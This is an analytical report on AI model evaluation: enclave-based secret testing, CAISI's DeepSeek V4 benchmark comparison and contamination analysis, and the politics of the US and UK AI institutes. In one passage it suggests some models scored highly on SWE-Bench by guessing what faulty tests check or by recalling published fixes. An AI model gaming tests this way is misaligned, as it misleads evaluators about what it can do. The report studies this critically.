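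Besides protecting confidentiality, giving the results only to the tester keeps the company from using them to tune its next version, at least until the tester publishes.

### The double-blind pilot

The pilot tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model that was about a year old when the company announced the pilot on 27 August 2026. The prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives harmful answers. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind AILuminate, keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed, and the pilot used prompts from that reserve. They covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech.

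The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, was the tester. It encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff judge them. The enclave ran in Google's cloud on a machine with one NVIDIA H100 processor. It used PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined that manages how code is uploaded and approved. A second test used prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. This test came after AVERI's, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The second test matters more for public testing because a national institute supplied the secret prompts.

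Trask and colleagues publish no scores from either test. The pilot shows that the procedure can be completed with a real commercial model and a real secret benchmark, but not how safe Gemini is. They also did not measure how much encryption reduces speed. Their figure of less than 5% comes from an article by NVIDIA, which makes the processor.

In their announcement, Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google cannot see the tester's prompts. The technical paper qualifies that claim. Google runs Gemini on its own software, and replacing all of it with open-source parts would have been too much work for the project. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and the checking tool couldn't confirm that the hidden parts kept to the agreed list. AVERI went ahead knowing this, so it relied on Google's good faith for the code it couldn't check, although the method is meant to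 remove the need for such trust.

Google's several roles add to the difficulty. It was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, so it was the party that was not supposed to see the questions. The usual argument for enclaves, that nobody can break one unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, is less reassuring here than when the cloud company has no stake in the test. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services sign and verify the attestation, so the tester has to trust Google for the proof as well. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, even though its source code is public, because every build uses a private signing key. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the others come from organisations involved in the work.

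A public host could remove much of this weakness by running the enclave on its own computers or in the cloud of a company with no stake in the result. The host would still depend on the chip makers, whose lowest layers of software are secret. If the secret keys burned into the chips leaked, attestations would prove nothing.

Model size is a further obstacle. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues write that leading models are growing beyond that, and they plan to extend the method to groups of machines with encrypted connections. However, they found that most of the delay came from people making legal agreements and reading code, rather than from computing. Such delays would be a serious problem for a service like AITE if NIST had to negotiate separately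 with every developer for each of several hundred tests.

Even a perfect enclave leaves two older problems unsolved. First, the tester knows that the model in the enclave answered the questions but can't see its weights, so it can't tell whether customers get the same model. An enclave would not have exposed Meta's specially tuned entry to LM Arena. Second, the company has to agree to the test and put in weeks of work, whereas anybody can buy access to an API. Enclave testing may therefore make participation bias worse, even though it protects the questions well.

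### From trial to public use

The pilot had a very small predecessor. In 2024 OpenMined worked with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, an American AI company, to run a test in an H100 enclave. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open-source model OpenAI had released in 2019, as a stand-in for its own. The test consisted of five rows from a set of biology questions, and neither side risked revealing a secret. MLCommons has since used Google's enclaves to test encrypted medical imaging models, an approach close to that of the hospital platforms described earlier.

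On 27 March, five months before Google DeepMind made its pilot public, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement between the US testing centre and OpenMined. The partners intend to use PySyft for evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, and NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The announcement gives no date for a first test and names no company willing to supply a model. It also doesn't mention AITE, which another division of NIST would launch that summer, and AITE's road map and test plans don't mention enclaves.

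## What private tests showed about DeepSeek V4

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its language models, so testers can run them privately without a secure enclave. In April 2026 the US testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran such a test on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It published the results on 1 May, about a week after the model's release. CAISI (2026) called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. The gap looked much smaller in DeepSeek's own figures.

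### Nine benchmarks, two of them hidden

The centre compared V4 with two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini) and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in public software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
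| PortBench (hidden) | Rewrites a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Answers expert science questions | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (hidden) | Works out the rule behind a visual puzzle | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solves contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
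| PUMaC 2024 | Solves contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Solves contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

The centre built PortBench itself. The model receives a command-line tool, a program operated by typing commands, and has to reproduce it in a different programming language. The other hidden set, 120 puzzles described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, an American non-profit. The centre calls both sets uncontaminated. That is a little too strong for the puzzles, because the foundation sends them to the servers of the companies it tests. The foundation requires those companies not to retain the puzzles but acknowledges that some may leak over time, which is why it calls the set "semi-private".

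According to the centre, it committed to the suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks by their results. This matters because dropping or adding two or three tests could have changed the verdict considerably. But the centre gives no date for the commitment and cites no public record of it. Only four of the nine benchmarks were in the suite of eight that CAISI used in late 2025 to test Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The five new ones include the three on which V4 did worst relative to GPT-5.5. The centre had good reason to replace some old tests, such as MMLU-Pro, on which all seven models in the earlier report scored within five points of each other. Even so, a dated public list of benchmarks, like the analysis plan that PI-CAI registered for its prostate study, would have removed the suspicion that the centre chose them by their results.

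### From right answers to a lag in months

To combine nine benchmarks into one number, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives every model i an ability θᵢ and every task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. Because the method estimates difficulty separately from ability, it can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

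The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability and is the same for every task. The centre reports ability on a scale where 200 points mean threefold odds. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800, a gap of 460, so GPT-5.5's odds are

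3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

times as high. (The centre's later reports describe the scale as tenfold odds per 400 points, which would make the ratio about 14. "Threefold" seems to be rounded down from 3.16.) A task that V4 solves half the time is one that GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time.

This can be consistent with the table, because a ratio that holds for each task shrinks when the tasks are pooled. On PortBench, 78% corresponds to odds of 3.5 and 44% to odds of 0.79, a ratio of only 4.5. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, which V4 solves 95%, 35% and 2% of the time, for an average of 44%. Multiplying the odds by 12.5 on every task raises the three rates to 99.6%, 87% and 20%, for an average of 69%. The pooled odds less than triple, because the better model has little room to improve on the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones.

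The assumption of a single ability is harder to defend. V4 almost matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solves less than half as many hacking puzzles, so a single score depends on how much weight each domain gets. The centre weighted its five domains (hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equally and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. If those weights apply to the nine tests V4 took, the hacking puzzles and the visual puzzles count for a fifth each and PortBench for a tenth. These three tests, on which V4 did worst, then make up half of its result, while the three mathematics contests together make up a fifth.

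In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models, Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert (2026) also trace the large gap to these three tests. They point out that the centre ran V4 on only some of the hacking puzzles and used the scoring model to estimate the rest. The centre also hasn't explained how it applied the formula, which is for tasks that a model either solves or fails, to PortBench, which gives partial credit.

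The centre estimated how far V4 lagged by finding an American model of about the same ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. The V4 report's table omits GPT-5, but the report on Kimi K2 Thinking gives GPT-5's scores on the four benchmarks used in both reports. V4 did better on all four: 74% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA, 96% against 92% on SMT and 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME. The centre may have changed its settings between the two reports, particularly for SWE-Bench Verified. Still, to match GPT-5 overall, V4 must have done worse on some of the other benchmarks, so the eight-month estimate averages a smaller lag on familiar public tests and a larger one elsewhere.

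Other measurements give smaller gaps. Brand and Lambert cite an index from the research group Epoch AI, which uses a similar scoring model but different benchmarks. It shows open models three to seven months behind since early 2025. The centre's graph shows the Chinese models falling further behind, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis on which the gap stays roughly constant. The centre's next evaluation also found a smaller gap. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months.

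### Contamination or a different kind of task

The centre contrasts its result with DeepSeek's technical report, whose figures, it says, would make V4 about as capable as American models released two months before it. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives V4 80.6% and Opus 4.6 80.8%. But the report's text estimates that V4 trails the best models by three to six months, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, a newsletter article on the release, described even that as too generous. DeepSeek and the centre therefore disagree about whether the lag is three to six months or eight.

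DeepSeek V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on a public software test and 34 points behind on a hidden one. A wider gap on the hidden test would be expected if DeepSeek had trained on the public one, but other models' scores also fell, including those of American models. The July report adds three more models to the comparison.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
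| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

V4 lost 30 points between the two tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini lost 32, and Opus 4.8 lost 26. If V4's drop were proof of contamination, GPT-5.4 mini's would be too. V4 and GPT-5.4 mini have nearly the same scores on both tests, which suggests that PortBench is simply harder for models of that strength.

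On a long task, a small difference in reliability can become a large difference in results. If a task requires 20 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the task 82% of the time. At 96% per step, it will complete the task only 44% of the time. PortBench gives partial credit, so this arithmetic doesn't apply exactly, but rewriting a whole program involves many more steps than correcting one fault.

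SWE-Bench Verified also understates the differences between good models. The flawed tasks that OpenAI found in its audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 84%, only three points above GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview score higher than that, perhaps because they guessed what a faulty test checked for or remembered the published fix. The understated differences on this public test may therefore account for part of the jump from seven points to 34.

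Contamination alone does not explain the results on the other benchmarks well either. Seven of the nine do not appear in DeepSeek's report. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of these (FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests) and fell far behind on the other three. The widest gap between V4 and GPT-5.5, 39 points, is on the hacking puzzles, which the July report describes as a public benchmark. V4's weakness seems to depend more on the kind of task than on whether the test items are secret. It does well on questions with a short answer, and badly on long computer tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. DeepSeek may still have trained V4 heavily on the kinds of task in popular benchmarks, which would produce a similar pattern without any leak.

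V4's score also depended on how the tester ran it. On the same public SWE-Bench items, V4 scored 80.6% when DeepSeek tested it and 74% when the centre did, while Opus 4.6 fell only from a published 80.8% to 79%. Contamination cannot explain V4's drop, because the items were the same. DeepSeek let V4 take up to 500 steps. The centre gave each model a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens per task, counting output in full, new input at 23% and all input, including text the model rereads at each step, at 2%. A run with 200,000 tokens of output, 300,000 of new input and 10 million of total input would use 469,000 of the budget. A fixed budget is fair in one sense, but it penalises a model that needs longer reasoning.

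Brand and Lambert object to the centre's simple setup, which gives the model basic tools and runs it in a loop. They argue that testers should use the coding programs that models are trained to work in. Better tools would probably raise every model's scores, but it isn't obvious which would gain most. The two disagree about this themselves, as Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

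### A comparison that could settle it

To isolate contamination, a tester needs a public set and a hidden set of the same kind and difficulty. The quantity to measure is

(V4's public score − V4's hidden score) − (reference model's public score − reference model's hidden score)

where the reference model is one that has not trained on the public items. With SWE-Bench Verified as the public set and PortBench as the hidden one, the result is −2 points if GPT-5.4 mini is the reference, 11 if it is Opus 4.6 and 27 if it is GPT-5.5. The answer depends entirely on the reference because the two tests measure different things. Nor is any of the three known to be clean, since OpenAI's questioning had drawn SWE-Bench solutions out of earlier models from both American companies.

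The ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles would allow a better comparison, because the public set closely matches the hidden one in difficulty. ARC Prize verifies outside entries only if their scores on the two sets are within three points. The centre reported V4's score only on the hidden set. Even with both scores, the comparison would detect only heavy contamination, because with 120 puzzles in each set, chance alone could easily produce a ten-point gap.

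For software, the centre could run V4 on ProgramBench, a public test that resembles PortBench. It has 200 tasks in which a model sees a finished command-line tool and its documentation and has to rebuild the program. bencalvert04 adapted it for a common test framework in *programbench*. If V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by as much on ProgramBench as on PortBench, the kind of work would be the more likely explanation for the gap. If it kept up on ProgramBench and fell behind only on PortBench, contamination would look much more probable.

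The cleanest experiment would be to publish a random half of PortBench and test later models on both halves. Random selection would make the halves equally difficult on average, so if models consistently scored higher on the published half, publication would have to be the cause. The centre would lose half its secret tasks, and the near-copies that Spiesberger and colleagues studied suggest that the published half would also help developers somewhat with the unpublished half.

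### Which companies received the questions

The centre ran V4 on rented processors, but its V4 report does not describe how it accessed the American models. For the July report, the centre queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs and ran the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on its own cloud servers. GPT-5.5's scores in the two reports match after rounding, so the centre probably used an API for the earlier tests too.

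The American companies, or the cloud firms that serve their models, have therefore received PortBench's tasks, and DeepSeek has not. The centre says that the test cases used for scoring are hidden, so the recipients got the tasks without those tests. The tasks could still help the companies' later models, and more so each time the centre reuses the benchmark. Neither report mentions a promise by the companies to delete them.

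Some evidence suggests that Anthropic, at least, has not trained on the leaked tasks. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, its score rose by eight points on SWE-Bench Verified but by less than one on PortBench. If Anthropic had trained on the leaked tasks, the PortBench score would be expected to rise more than the SWE-Bench Verified score.

The centre also had access that ordinary customers lack. For the capability tests in the July report, it tested GPT-5.5 and the newer Anthropic models with their outer safety filters switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This makes sense for measuring what models can do, and V4 had no such filters on the centre's servers either. But a buyer of GPT-5.5 would get a version that refuses some of the hacking tasks.

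### A home referee with private questions

Some people will doubt a government agency that ranks its own country's companies first, partly on questions nobody else can read. The Decoder remarks that the centre "likely has its own political agenda". The Hacker News commenter ollin thought that DeepSeek had probably tuned V4 for public benchmarks, but also gave the less charitable reading, that American models win on tests only the American government can run. ollin also suspected that a Chinese tester might reach the opposite conclusion. Either tester could bias the ranking without cheating or noticing, by looking harder for faults in the setup when a favoured model does badly.

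The centre checked its setup for faults by reproducing DeepSeek's published score of 90% on GPQA-Diamond. That shows the model was running properly, but it is little evidence that the setup worked for long tasks with tools, since GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions. On SWE-Bench Verified, the one long task that both sides ran, the centre did not reproduce DeepSeek's figure.

Outsiders still know very little about PortBench. In May the centre promised an in-depth description, but the July assessment contains only two sentences about it. They restate the task and add that the score is the maximum percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passed. They don't explain whether "maximum" refers to several attempts or to the best moment in one attempt. No fuller description seems to have appeared since. The centre hasn't stated the number of tasks either, but GLM-5.2's margin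 of error of 4.5 points implies that there are at most about 120 independent tasks. V4's margin is 5.4 points and GPT-5.5's is 2.6, so chance cannot account for the 34-point gap between them. The centre could publish the number of tasks, the programming languages and a few retired examples without revealing the rest of the test.

Some of the evidence for a gap comes from tests that can be run outside the centre. The ARC Prize Foundation owns the visual puzzles and publishes its own ranking. In August, the foundation gave an updated V4 Pro 61.3%, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had already reached 92.5%. By October, a smaller DeepSeek model had reached 78.1%, close to GPT-5.5's result in the centre's May report, although the foundation and the centre combine the puzzle scores differently.

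In July the centre and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. The 41 weaknesses form a public benchmark, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat that part. The joint test only partly answers the charge of national bias, because Britain is an American ally, the centre shared the work and the test covered only hacking.

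DeepSeek's private tests gave mixed results. Its engineers supplied about 200 programming tasks from their own work, and the company kept 30. V4 passed 67% of those 30, against 70% for Opus 4.5, an older model than the one the centre used. The gap is only one task, but V4 did not lead on DeepSeek's own hidden tasks either. In a separate set of 30 Chinese office tasks, human judges who didn't know which model had produced each answer rated V4 at least equal to Opus 4.6 in 63% of comparisons. That result would be more useful than PortBench to a company whose staff write reports in Chinese.

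In 2026 the centre also published a finding favourable to DeepSeek, that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The differences ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had listed cost among the areas where the company's models lagged.

That comparison uses only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because the centre excluded the others for doing significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or costing significantly more per token. The choice turned out to be reasonable, since the two models have similar ability scores (800 and 749). But the comparison doesn't show whether V4 is better value than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, which cost more and solve more tasks.

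The calculation also includes only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failed attempts. The price advantage comes only from public tests, because the calculation excludes both hidden benchmarks. The centre's cost method could not handle PortBench's partial credit, and technical problems spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run on the visual puzzles.

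## Who controls the government AI institutes

The Commerce Department created the US testing centre in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre stayed open after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, but because no act of Congress established it, a later commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it. The British institute that helped it test Kimi K3 has no law of its own either. The European Union, by contrast, gave its AI Office legal powers over the companies it supervises.

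### From safety institute to industry contact

The centre cannot make a company hand over a model, so it has to ask for access. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements*. Later that year the American and British institutes published the results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

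In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that the old standards would no longer limit innovators. NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay inside NIST and become industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI.

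The department's announcement of the new name also listed the centre's duties, as reported by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy. NIST's current page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists much the same duties. The centre is to help write voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks", such as AI help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for hidden backdoors and malign influence. Abroad, it is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and work for American dominance of international standards.

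The same office therefore examines American companies and defends their interests abroad. Nothing suggests that this has changed a score. But Bansal and Maini worried about private firms that both serve and rank AI developers, and a public body can have a similar conflict of roles.

### A director for four days

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but dropped him within days. There are two accounts of why. In the department's version, which Mitchell published on 23 April, Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when officials decided to "move in a different direction". They instead picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

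Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes unnamed people who told The Washington Post that Burns started work on Monday and that the White House pushed him out on Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk.

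The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and on who made the decision, and no public document resolves either point. The Post's version of the motive is more convincing, because the department can hardly have learned anything important about Burns's career in those four days, and an objection from the White House would explain the sudden change.

There was a reasonable argument against appointing Burns, because the centre tests models from Anthropic and its rivals, and a director who had just left one of those companies might favour it, or appear to. The department didn't make that argument in public. If the real objection was the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, the White House was choosing the centre's director based on its own relations with a company the centre tests.

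### Agreements with five companies

On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. They allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's bulletin *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

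That brought the number of companies to five, not including Meta, which also develops large models. A voluntary system has the same participation bias here as in face recognition or eye screening, although turnout was much better among the largest American developers, five of which joined, than in the London test, which eight of 25 companies joined.

Six days later the details had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the old address showed an error message on 11 May and later redirected to the centre's own site. Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, says the department gave no explanation. Removing the page doesn't cancel the agreements, and the centre's current list of duties still includes signing such agreements. But outsiders need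 to know the terms on which the centre tests private companies to judge, for instance, whether a company can veto the publication of a bad result.

### The order to stop publishing

Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a way to measure models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for working with developers. Companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for 90 days.

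The order makes the benchmarking classified and assigns it to the treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Classification protects a benchmark very well against contamination, but it hides the design that Truong and colleagues want made public, and buyers may never see the scores.

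A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. The centre would continue to test models and share results inside the government. Some officials reportedly thought that the executive order was giving work the centre already did to a new group.

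No written instruction seems to be public, but the centre's publications offer a partial check on the report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | The centre publishes its assessment of DeepSeek V4 | NIST's website |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | The order itself |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause | Unnamed sources |
| 8 July | The centre completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 | NIST's website |
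| 17 July | The centre publishes that assessment | NIST's website |
| 23 July | The American and British institutes publish their test of Kimi K3 | NIST's website |
| 12 August | They update the Kimi K3 report | NIST's website |
| 24 November | The centre publishes draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI | NIST's website |

If the pause covered everything, it had ended by 17 July. It may have been short, or officials may have allowed exceptions. It may also have applied only to some models, which best fits what the centre has published. Both July reports are about Chinese models, as all its assessments since the 2025 renaming seem to be, with American models included for comparison. The administration had asked for such reports in its AI Action Plan, and American companies came out ahead in these.

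If officials did make an exception for Chinese models, clearing the reports can't have taken long. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports nine days between completion and release. The Kimi K3 report came out a week after the model did. That report also had a British co-owner, which could have published its own results if Washington had objected.

The pause may have changed little about what the public learned of American models. The centre does not seem to have published a full assessment of a new American model since the joint test of o1 in December 2024, well before the reported order. This may be because the centre can test a Chinese model with public weights without permission, but sees unreleased American models under agreements that may well require confidentiality. The June report describes a White House decision about publication, whereas earlier limits could have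 come from the companies' terms or the centre's own caution.

The centre seems to have published no further model assessments since the Kimi K3 report. NIST's list of AI news showed none in early December, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the GLM-5.2 assessment. The centre has kept publishing guidance, including practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and the draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comments until 22 February 2027. This guidance is meant to help others test models, and buyers can't learn from it how any particular model performed.

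### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration has said little publicly about its reasons for the pause. The Wall Street Journal linked it to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, did not address the pause directly but described AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort".

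Both reasons have some merit. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills can help an attacker choose a tool. If three agencies are about to decide which models count as dangerous, a separate verdict from a small office in the Commerce Department could confuse companies.

But the need for coordination justifies a delay of a few months at most. The order's 60 days ran out at the beginning of August, and it is hard to see why that reason should still apply in December. The government also applied the security argument inconsistently. The Kimi K3 report disclosed that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and it appeared four days before Moonshot AI's target date for letting anyone download the model. The American models were more capable, which may explain the different treatment, but the government could have published a summary for them too, with the dangerous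 details removed.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) published, he supported giving the NSA a role and accepted that advanced models raise serious security questions. But he argued that published tests help American researchers and companies improve, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible", which leaves room to keep dangerous results secret.

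The centre then lost its second director of the year. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July, three months after his appointment, as Axios' *Scoop* reported. An unnamed official said the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only on 30 June, also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

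In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the centre's lack of a permanent director dangerous while Chinese models were improving fast (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. Under the AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study this and publish its findings "as appropriate". NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment fits the complaint, since it covers the model's abilities, safeguards and security but not its political content.

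Khanna's letter is inconsistent about Fall's departure. One paragraph calls it a resignation, and another asks why the White House "abruptly ousted" both directors, Fall and Burns. Public evidence that the White House intervened exists only in Burns's case, and it comes from unnamed sources. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, including the reasons for blocking reports and for removing the details of the agreements.

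### A second new name and a line to the White House

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and its use spread through the government. NIST's general AI page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties stayed much the same, with "SI" in place of "AI".

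Researchers usually distinguish superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost everything, from the ordinary AI products that NIST also measures. The name is a small matter, but a measurement agency depends on using words precisely, and NIST adopted a president's usage for its own subject.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported a more serious change. Its article, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two former officials who say the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The article doesn't name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim is therefore weaker evidence than Fall's resignation, which the department confirmed.

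The centre already formally answers to the president through NIST and the commerce secretary, so an informal line to the White House would add no legal power. It would, however, let officials influence a test without leaving a written instruction or going through the NIST director, whose agency has a reputation for neutral measurement to protect. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might soften or hold back findings to please the technology industry. The article gives no example of an altered finding.

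Others thought that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. It had lacked influence before. According to Transformer, the centre had only a peripheral role when the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and when it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall was reportedly briefed on what one of the Anthropic models could do, and the centre seems to have tested it days before it went offline. But the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a similar shift of influence among officials as two of the president's main AI advisers stepped back.

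The centre is not much use if nobody consults it, but moving it closer to those advisers to gain influence would give them more chances to interfere. Congress could instead strengthen its standing through legislation. In late June the House Science Committee considered a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the centre's role into law and raise its yearly funding to $20 million. Later directors could then at least point to a statute when someone asked them to drop part of the job.

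### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has a similar legal position and a much larger budget. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched it in November 2023, the same week the US announced its own institute. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff work for a minister. No act of Parliament sets out its duties or protects its existence, and it cannot order a company to do anything.

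Published estimates imply that the British institute has a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the American funding, but it counts $15 million for the American centre because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer also says the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

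The British institute, like the American centre, tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies. The companies benefit because skilled outsiders look for weaknesses before criminals do. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable mention several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that the American centre found. This suggests that the British institute, which is larger, was more useful to the companies, but it is not conclusive, because the companies write these documents and the American centre may have reported its findings privately.

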